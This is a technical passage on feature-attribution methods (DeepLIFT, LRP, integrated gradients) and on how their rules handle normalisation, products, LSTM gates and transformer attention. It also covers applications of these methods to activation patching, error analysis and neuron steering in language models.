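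In the middle column, even the sign of the ordinary gradient's total is wrong. The last row matters for the equalities because it differs from gradient times input even with a zero reference. Averaging over the orders includes the case where $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ is still 0, which raises the maximum, but on the straight line from zero to (3, 1), $x_1$ is always larger and $x_2$ never affects the maximum. A bias-free ReLU network that calls an elementwise maximum can therefore get different scores from Captum's DeepLIFT and from gradient times input.

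innsight's average-pooling option is also available for DeepLIFT. With weights of ½, it gives 1.5 and 0.5 at (3, 1) from a zero reference, which sum to 2 instead of 3. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* also found that max pooling caused most of the disagreement between its results and those of SHAP for DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several references. SHAP compares the pooled values of the two passes and uses the larger one, while innsight and Captum 0.6.0 did not. Captum's newer code does make this comparison, so its results may now be closer to SHAP's.

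### Should the scores depend on how a function is written?

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for every input must get equal attributions. Gradient times input and integrated gradients satisfy this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function. Rescale does not, as the two versions of the maximum show. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce different parameters that compute the same function, so they want attributions that don't depend on which parameters it produces.

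They illustrate the problem with two ReLU networks that differ only in where they subtract 1:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are always equal, and both are 1 at (3, 1). With a zero reference, Rescale gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

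Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that fail, but on ReLU networks this depends on whether its denominators include the biases. Without the biases, LRP gives the same two pairs of scores as Rescale. With them, it equals gradient times input, which is invariant, so it gives 3 and −1 for both networks. With other activation functions, LRP can fail whether or not the biases are included, as when shifting a sigmoid changed its scores.

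One defence of layerwise rules is that they use a network's structure on purpose. Two networks may reach the same output by different steps, and someone who wants to know how a network works may care about those steps. For example, a neuron in a deeper layer can be inactive at both the reference and the input but active somewhere on the line between them. DeepLIFT Rescale gives this neuron a factor of zero, whereas integrated gradients counts its effect along the line, even though the neuron contributes nothing in either of the two cases the user wants to compare.

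The reply is convincing for structure the network learned, such as a neuron that detects a DNA motif, but much weaker for the maximum, where the structure depends on which function a programmer called.

tangermeme's documentation has a practical case. A DNA model predicts a profile of 1,000 values, and a wrapper reduces them to a single number by multiplying each value by its softmax probability and adding up the products. The software did not recognise the wrapper as nonlinear, and the scores missed the output difference by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the whole wrapper caused an error, because the Rescale code requires a layer's input and output to have the same shape. The solution was to put the multiplication in a layer of its own and register only that. The gaps then shrank to about $10^{-7}$, although the model computed exactly what it had before.

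Even then, a small gap confirms only that the total is correct. The softmax makes each product depend on all 1,000 values, but the registered rule assigns the product's whole change to the value at the same position.

### Batch normalisation, residual additions and average pooling

Batch normalisation rescales activations to keep them in a steady range. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of examples. At inference it uses a stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, along with a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

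$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = a z + c, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}, \quad c = \beta - a\mu.$$

With these values fixed, the layer is a weighted sum of one input, with weight $a$ and bias $c$. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, is a weighted sum with weights of 1. Average pooling over $n$ values is a weighted sum with weights of $1/n$. All three keep their ordinary derivatives in the modified gradient, so the earlier propositions apply to them.

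Engineers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer to save computation. If LRP counts the biases, this does not change its scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with a bias of 1, so $z = 4$. Batch normalisation with $a = ½$ and $c = 1$ turns this into $y = 3$, which has a relevance of 3. It passes 2 of this to $z$ and leaves 1 with its shift. The neuron then passes 1 and 0.5 to its inputs. In the merged layer the contributions are 1 and 0.5 and the bias is 1.5, so the inputs again receive 1 and 0.5. In general, the intermediate value cancels:

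$$\frac{w_i x_i}{z} \cdot \frac{a z}{y}\, R_y = \frac{a\, w_i x_i}{y}\, R_y.$$

Other treatments of the bias do not have this property. Dividing each bias's relevance equally among the inputs gives scores of 1.875 and 1.125 with separate layers and 1.75 and 1.25 after merging. Leaving the biases out of the denominators gives 2 and 1 both before and after merging in this example, but it can give different scores when batch normalisation comes before the neuron. If the inputs are 2 and 1, and batch normalisation adds 1 to the first before a neuron sums them to 4, the scores are 3 and 1 with separate layers and about 2.67 and 1.33 after merging. Including the biases in the denominators gives 2 and 1 in both cases.

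Merging can also change DeepLIFT's scores. innsight applies RevealCancel only if the activation function belongs to a linear or convolutional layer or comes immediately after one, and otherwise uses Rescale. Batch normalisation between a convolution and its activation function therefore switches the rule to Rescale, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* notes. Under Rescale, merging has no effect, because the shift cancels in the difference between the two passes.

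A network with batch normalisation usually has biases even if its convolutions have none, because $c$ is rarely zero. Removing $\beta$ alone is not enough to eliminate these biases, since subtracting the stored mean also shifts the values. For the same reason, a check that adds the bias terms to the gradient times input scores must multiply the derivative with respect to $\beta$ by $c$ rather than $\beta$.

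None of this holds if the model is still in training mode, where the output for one example depends on the rest of the batch. Captum runs the inputs and their references through the network as a single batch, so in training mode the reference would alter the normalisation of the input it is compared with.

### Which output to explain

The softmax at the end of a classifier computes the probability of class $t$ from the class scores $s_k$:

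$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Explanations usually start from the score $s_t$ instead of the softmax probability, partly because the softmax levels off when one score is much larger than the others, as a sigmoid does. With two classes and scores of 10 and 0, the derivative of the first probability with respect to its own score is 0.000045. The probability also depends on every other class score, so its gradient mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the rest.

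The proof for LRP also requires the output's starting relevance to equal the weighted sum in the last denominator. Otherwise, as Shrikumar and colleagues explain, that denominator doesn't cancel. If a program starts with the probability $p_t$ but applies the LRP rule to the class score $s_t$, every attribution is $p_t/s_t$ times its gradient times input value. A negative class score therefore reverses the signs of the attributions, which is the same problem that occurs with a sigmoid output.

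When attribution starts from the class score, a feature that raises all the scores equally gets a high attribution without affecting any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by averaging each neuron's weights into all the classes and subtracting that average from each of those weights. If a neuron with an activation of 2 has weights of 4, 3 and 2 into three classes, its contributions change from 8, 6 and 4 to 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same because the correction changes all the class scores by the same amount.

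innsight skips the last activation function by default. Captum can also explain the probability, by breaking the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division and applying a DeepLIFT rule to each. Softmax code normally subtracts the largest score from all of them first, so that the exponentials do not overflow. This leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the numbers that go into the exponentials and therefore their Rescale factors. Captum needs an extra rule just to account for the subtraction.

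## Networks that multiply activations: gated recurrent networks and transformers

LSTMs and transformers multiply activations by one another, which the propositions for linear layers and single-input activation functions do not cover. An LSTM multiplies stored values by gates between 0 and 1. A transformer multiplies vectors by attention weights computed from the same input. Many recent transformers also multiply pairs of activations in their feed-forward layers.

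LRP needs extra rules for steps that multiply activations. With the rules now in use, a program can still compute LRP as a modified gradient times the input. But the scores differ from those of ordinary gradient times input, even in a network that has no biases and uses ReLU as its only activation function.

### Why a product needs its own rule

An activation function has one input, so one factor is enough to describe its backward step. A product has two inputs, and its derivative with respect to one of them is the value of the other. Take

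$$h = ab, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $x = (2, 1)$, both $a$ and $b$ are 1, so $h = 1$. At a reference of zero, $a$, $b$ and $h$ are all 0, so complete attributions would sum to 1.

Rescale's factor is ½ at the first ReLU, whose pre-activation rises from −1 to 1, and 1 at the second. Suppose a program overrides the derivatives only at the activation functions and keeps the ordinary ones at the product, which are $b = 1$ with respect to $a$ and $a = 1$ with respect to $b$. The scores are then $2 \cdot ½ \cdot 1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$ for $x_2$, which sum to 2, twice the change in $h$.

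The excess comes from the part of the change that needs both factors. If $a$ and $b$ are the actual values, then

$$\Delta(ab) = b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b - \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The ordinary derivatives give the first two terms but not the third, so they count the joint effect twice. Rescale therefore did not satisfy completeness on the LSTM in the Sensitivity-n experiment.

The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a rule for products that divides the joint effect equally. Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference value and actual value:

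$$m_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{b} + b), \qquad m_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{a} + a).$$

Both multipliers are ½ here, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5. Integrated gradients gives a third answer. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first ReLU is inactive for the first half of the way, so only the second half counts:

$$R_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.75, \qquad R_2 = \int_{1/2}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = 0.25.$$

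| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rescale, ordinary derivatives at the product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale, 2016 product rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The equal split makes sense because neither input raises $h$ from the reference by itself, and removing either one at (2, 1) brings $h$ to zero. Integrated gradients favours $x_1$ because, along the path from the reference to (2, 1), $x_2$ has already covered half its range before $x_1$ has any effect.

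### Counting degrees

Euler's theorem, which proved completeness for bias-free ReLU networks, also predicts how far gradient times input will miss the output on other networks. If scaling the input by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$, the function has degree $k$, and the theorem gives

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = k\,F(x).$$

Bias-free ReLU networks are homogeneous of degree 1. The product of two bias-free ReLU units has degree 2, because doubling the input doubles both units and quadruples their product. Its gradient times input scores therefore sum to twice its output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is 2 at (2, 1), and each input gets a score of 2, for a total of 4. The same holds for $h$ if the bias term is included, since its input scores of 2 and 1 and its bias term of −1 sum to 2, which is twice $h$.

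Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. RMSNorm, a simpler version that many language models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Without the small constant, doubling the vector leaves the result of either unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both double. Both therefore have degree 0, so gradient times input scores sum to zero for any output that depends on the vector only through the normalised values.

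If RMSNorm receives the vector (1, 7), the root mean square is 5 and the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4). When the output to explain is the second entry, 1.4, the partial derivatives are −0.028 and 0.004, and multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of −0.028 and 0.028. The scores cancel, as they must by the theorem, and neither is close to 1.4. With the small constant included, their sum is not exactly zero but is still negligible.

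In most language models, a residual connection carries a copy of the vector around every normalisation layer except the last, so gradient times input scores at earlier layers need not sum to zero. Just before the last normalisation layer, the scores for any next-word prediction sum to almost zero, however high the predicted probability. BERT normalises its summed embeddings at the start, so the scores for its input also sum to almost zero.

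### Gates in LSTMs

The first widely used repair for products concerned LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates a cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ come from sigmoids. They control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new candidate $g_t$ to add, and how much of the result to pass on.

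Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish the gate in each product from the signal that it controls. Their rule gives the signal all of the product's relevance and the gate none:

$$R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = 0.$$

They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A signal of 2 contributes 1.8 to the next step if the gate is at 0.9 and only 0.2 if the gate is at 0.1, so the gate's value still affects the signal's relevance. With the gates held fixed, each product is linear in its signal, so the degree is 1 again. The sums that feed the gates no longer affect the backward pass, and neither does LRP's instability at sigmoids with pre-activations near zero.

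The drawback is that a word that acts only through a gate gets no relevance. For example, a sentiment model might process "not good" by letting "not" close the gate on the signal from "good". LRP would then give "good" whatever relevance gets through and give "not" none, although "not" is the reason for the low score. In a real LSTM, "not" also feeds the candidate $g_t$ and can receive relevance there, but that relevance does not measure its effect on the gate.

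### Rules for transformers

A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and updates it over many layers. In the attention part of a layer, position $j$ computes a score $Z_{ji}$ for every position $i$ by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. A softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ji}$, and the output is a weighted sum of value vectors:

$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i.$$

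The feed-forward part, or MLP, contains the activation functions. Normalisation layers usually come before both.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the failures of gradient times input to attention and layer normalisation. Their remedy treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants in the backward pass, which makes both operations linear. With the root mean square fixed at 5, the scores in the RMSNorm example become 0 and 1.4.

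Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected that treating attention weights as constants leaves unexplained how the model computes them. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product $A_{ji}V_i$ equally between the weight and the value (the half rule), then propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

All these rules can be written as small changes to the model's code. A stop-gradient operation, $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, returns its argument unchanged in the forward pass but counts as a constant in the backward pass. PyTorch calls it `detach`. The edits leave every output of the model as it was:

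| Step | Original | Edited for LRP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM gate | $\text{gate} \cdot \text{signal}$ | $\mathrm{sg}(\text{gate}) \cdot \text{signal}$ |
| Layer normalisation | $(x_i - \mu)/\sigma$ | $(x_i - \mu)/\mathrm{sg}(\sigma)$ |
| Attention with fixed weights | $\sum_i A_{ji} V_i$ | $\sum_i \mathrm{sg}(A_{ji})\, V_i$ |
| Half rule | $ab$ | $\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 \mathrm{sg}(ab)$ |
| Identity rule | $f(z)$ | $z \cdot \mathrm{sg}\big(f(z)/z\big)$ |

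The identity rule is for activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Its name refers to relevance, which passes through the function unchanged. Because the ratio counts as a constant, the derivative of the edited expression is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\Big[z \cdot \mathrm{sg}\big(f(z)/z\big)\Big] = \frac{f(z)}{z},$$

which is the factor that Ancona and colleagues derived for epsilon-LRP. For GELU and SiLU it equals the gate, so some programs fix the gate instead of computing the ratio, which also avoids 0/0 at $z = 0$.

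The half rule uses $b/2$ instead of $b$ as the derivative of the product with respect to $a$. If $G$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to the product, the product has relevance $abG$, and each factor receives $\tfrac12 abG$. In the earlier example $h$, $a$ and $b$ each receive relevance ½. All of $b$'s relevance goes to $x_2$. The pre-activation of $a$ is $2 - 1$, so $x_1$ receives 1 and the bias receives −½.

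Many language models need both rules at once, because their MLPs compute products of the form $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) \cdot v$. At $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ this is 1.46:

| Backward pass | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Identity rule only | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| Identity rule and half rule | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The identity rule removes the excess caused by the SiLU's curvature, which leaves exactly twice the output. The half rule then corrects the doubling.

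AttnLRP's softmax rule looks more complicated than the others, but it needs no edit at all. In the notation of You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, for one position's scores $Z_i$ and weights $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big).$$

If we write each relevance as $R_{A_k} = A_k G_k$, the right-hand side becomes $Z_i A_i (G_i - \sum_k A_k G_k)$. The factor multiplying $Z_i$ is the backward step of a softmax, so LRP and gradient times input give the same attributions at this layer.

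They also share its weakness. When all the attention scores are equal, the relevances $R_{Z_i}$ sum to zero, whatever the total relevance arriving at the attention weights. You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule does not. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, note that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation and use it anyway, because it was more faithful to the model than its competitors in earlier tests.

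### A modified gradient, but not the ordinary one

For every rule in the table of edits, LRP can be computed as gradient times input once the code has been edited, which takes about as much compute as a backward pass. For transformers, the resulting scores differ from gradient times input on the original model, because normalisation layers, smooth activation functions and products all have factors that differ from their derivatives. The two methods give the same scores for ReLU networks, where no edit is necessary.

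Tan and colleagues write the relevance of a hidden state as the state times $\partial \Delta\ell / \partial h$. This factor looks like the ordinary gradient, and only their description of the altered backward pass shows that it is not. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repeat the statement that LRP-0 equals gradient times input for linear layers, but this equality does not extend to a whole transformer.

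A comparison by Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, shows how large the gap can be. They explained the predictions of a vision transformer, ViT-b-16, on 1,000 images, then blurred the image patches step by step, once starting with the highest-scoring patches and once with the lowest-scoring. The area between the two resulting curves is large if the scores separate important patches from unimportant ones:

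| Method | Area between the curves | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.02 | – |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not measurable |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 |
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 |

Gradient times input did no better than chance. The edits for products and normalisation may not explain the whole difference, because in this test DynamicLRP, the method Lee and Millan Arias propose, also used the gamma rule, with a gamma of 130 in the convolutional layer. That rule differs from the gradient for a separate reason.

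DynamicLRP computes relevance without needing a gradient in any form. Lee and Millan Arias define a rule for each basic tensor operation, such as adding, multiplying or reshaping, and the method applies these rules as it goes through the record that PyTorch keeps for automatic differentiation. Earlier LRP software defines rules for whole modules, so new architectures need new code. Rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, speech and vision models and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

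PyTorch saves only the values it needs to compute gradients. Both derivatives of $a + b$ are 1, so an addition stores neither $a$ nor $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder at the addition, continues until it reaches an operation that stored the missing values, recomputes what it needs from there, and completes the postponed step.

The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for additions divides relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. For $3 + (-1) = 2$ with a relevance of 2, it assigns 1.5 and 0.5, where LRP-0 assigns 3 and −1. The rule therefore doesn't count the −1 as evidence against the output. It also gives the two inputs of one addition different factors, so the result is no longer a gradient modified only at the activation functions.

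### RelP: LRP in place of gradients for patching

Activation patching tests which component of a language model produces a behaviour. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all these output changes at once by multiplying the change in each component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient at the first prompt.

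RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces that gradient with LRP's modified gradient $\rho$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \rho .$$

Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Its formula resembles DeepLIFT's because both multiply by a difference. But Rescale computes its slopes between the two inputs, while $\rho$ depends only on the original input, so the estimates made with $\rho$ need not add up to the change in the output.

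The RMSNorm example shows why this substitution can help. Suppose the original activation is (1, 7) and the patch is (7, 1). The second normalised entry falls from 1.4 to 0.2, a change of −1.2. Attribution patching estimates

$$6 \cdot (-0.028) + (-6) \cdot 0.004 = -0.192.$$

With the root mean square held at 5, the estimate is $-6 \cdot 0.2 = -1.2$, which is exact because both vectors have the same root mean square. If the patch changed the root mean square, holding it fixed would introduce an error of its own.

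Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on the indirect object task. A typical prompt names two people who went somewhere, then says that one of them gave an object to, and the model should complete it with the other name. There were 100 pairs of prompts, which differed in which person was the giver. The output was the difference between the logits (scores before the softmax) of the two names. For each kind of component, the table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

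| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
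| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP came closer to activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

These gains came from very few changes. All the models used LRP-0 for linear layers, the identity rule for activation functions and a fixed scale for normalisation. Qwen2 and Gemma2 also needed the half rule, because their MLPs multiply activations. None of the models had a special rule for attention, so the method kept the ordinary gradient there. The whole improvement for GPT-2 and Pythia therefore comes from the changes at the normalisation layers and the GELUs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not test these two changes separately, but their discussion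 of the residual stream points to normalisation. They cite an earlier finding by Nanda, a co-author, that attribution patching fails there because the activations are large and layer normalisation disrupts the linear approximation.

RelP's correlations were lower on Qwen2-7B, the only model above 3 billion parameters, at 0.55 to 0.62. The method may get worse with size, but one model from one family is not enough evidence to tell.

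In a second experiment, the researchers looked for circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a task, in this case choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The components were features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. The researchers used 300 examples to find circuits in Pythia-70M, then kept only the circuit active and measured how much of the model's performance remained on 100 new examples. RelP's circuits did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps of gradient computation. About 100 features recovered most of the model's performance, whereas recovering half took roughly 1,500 individual neurons.

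### Why a language model chose the wrong token

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study mistakes on four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They then attributed the difference between these two tokens' logits to the preceding tokens. Preceding tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong token, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the alternative.

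In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma even though the instructions forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative score, as it did for Qwen3-4B on the same text, but for Qwen3-0.6B it did not. Tan and colleagues call this error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

On three of the benchmarks, the LRP heatmap alone showed a recognisable pattern in most cases. On mathematics, the researchers could not explain many mistakes even after tracing relevance from layer to layer. In one, the model estimated that $1.0175^{20}$ begins with 1.40 rather than 1.41, a kind of error that no word in the prompt causes.

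The method's scores also reflected changes between models. When Qwen3-0.6B failed to follow instructions, the instruction part of the prompt had a non-negative total score in that model and a clearly negative one in the 1.7B and 4B versions. Where the larger models still made the mistake, their scores looked nearly the same as the small model's.

Relevance here is computed with an ordinary backward pass through an edited model, so Tan and colleagues could speed up the layer-to-layer tracing by batching copies of the input, each with a different starting point. For a 252-token prompt, a batch of 16 reduced the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.09. The benefit shrinks for long prompts, and at 1,508 tokens a batch of 16 was slower than a batch of 8.

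These cases don't justify conclusions about all errors. Only about 200 of the 926 failures met the criteria, and most of the others were excluded because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. The researchers also labelled the patterns by hand, knowing which words should have mattered. Firmer evidence comes from masking the highest-scoring tokens, about two per case on average, which was enough to reverse the model's preference for the wrong token.

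### Choosing which neurons to change

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, use LRP's modified gradient to steer a model. They look for a small set of neurons in the attention heads that, when changed, make the model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. For each neuron, they take the average difference in activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, and multiply it by this gradient. The neurons with the largest products form the starting set. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts which neurons to change and by how much.

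They tested 12 tasks, half of which have answers that already appear in the prompt (extractive tasks) and half of which do not (abstractive tasks). Two simpler versions of the method skip the repeated adjustment, and differ only in whether they use the ordinary gradient or LRP's. With 64 neurons, the average accuracies were:

| Model and task type | Ordinary gradient | LRP gradient | LRP gradient, then adjustment |
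|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Ernst and colleagues conclude that both the LRP gradient and the adjustment contribute consistently, but the table supports this only for the adjustment, which improved every row by at least 14 percentage points. The LRP gradient helped in three of the six rows and hurt in the other three, with an average gain of about 3 points. With several thousand neurons instead of 64, it helped in four of six, with an average gain of about 5 points.

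Products again explain part of this. In an example from the paper, a network computes $x^2$ by multiplying two copies of $x$. Adding $\delta_1$ to $x$ before the copying and $\delta_2$ to one of the copies changes the output by the sum of their separate effects plus $\delta_1 \delta_2$. No method that assigns one coefficient to each neuron can represent this extra term, whichever gradient supplies the coefficients, but recomputing the gradient after the first change captures it.

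### Where LRP and leave-one-out scores diverge

The half rule has a defect that becomes visible with three factors. You and colleagues take $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where $y = 24$. A program has to multiply two of the factors first, and the choice affects the attributions:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, computed as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
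| Half rule, computed as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time, as Occlusion-1 does. With three factors, the half rule gives half the relevance to the factor multiplied in last and a quarter to each of the other two. These shares depend on the order of multiplication, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Gradient times input satisfies implementation invariance and matches leave-one-out here, but its attributions sum to three times the output because the function has degree 3. Dividing them by that degree gives the integrated gradients scores. The half rule makes the same correction for a single product of two bias-free ReLU units, but it corrects one product at a time, so it cannot treat three factors equally.

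Attention contains the same kind of triple product, of queries, keys and values, but a softmax in the middle fixes the order of computation. You and colleagues removed the softmax so that the product could be computed in either order. They trained a small attention network on handwritten digits, to 85% accuracy, and computed the product both ways with the same weights. The outputs were identical, but AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were close to zero, at 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance to the order of computation does not by itself bring a method closer to leave-one-out.

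They then turned to BERT, fine-tuned on two sets of film reviews, SST, which consists of short sentences, and IMDB, which has much longer texts. They compared AttnLRP with the older approach of Ali and colleagues, which they call CP-LRP and which keeps the attention weights fixed. The right-hand columns give a deletion test like the one for the vision transformer, where higher is better:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
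|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences, holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the gain mainly to skipping AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation that can be poor when removing a word changes the attention scores a lot. But CP-LRP also gives the value vectors all the relevance instead of half, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. On the long reviews, the changes made almost no difference.

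You et al. suggest deriving one rule for a whole attention block instead of one for each multiplication, much as merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer removes one source of arbitrary differences. They have not derived such a rule.

Low agreement with leave-one-out is also weaker evidence against LRP than it seems. On the long reviews, both LRP variants scored about twice as high as leave-one-out on the deletion test. A long review usually contains several words that express the same opinion, so leave-one-out can give all of them low scores, as it does with the inputs of the saturated two-input network. The deletion test removes many words together, so it can measure their combined effect.
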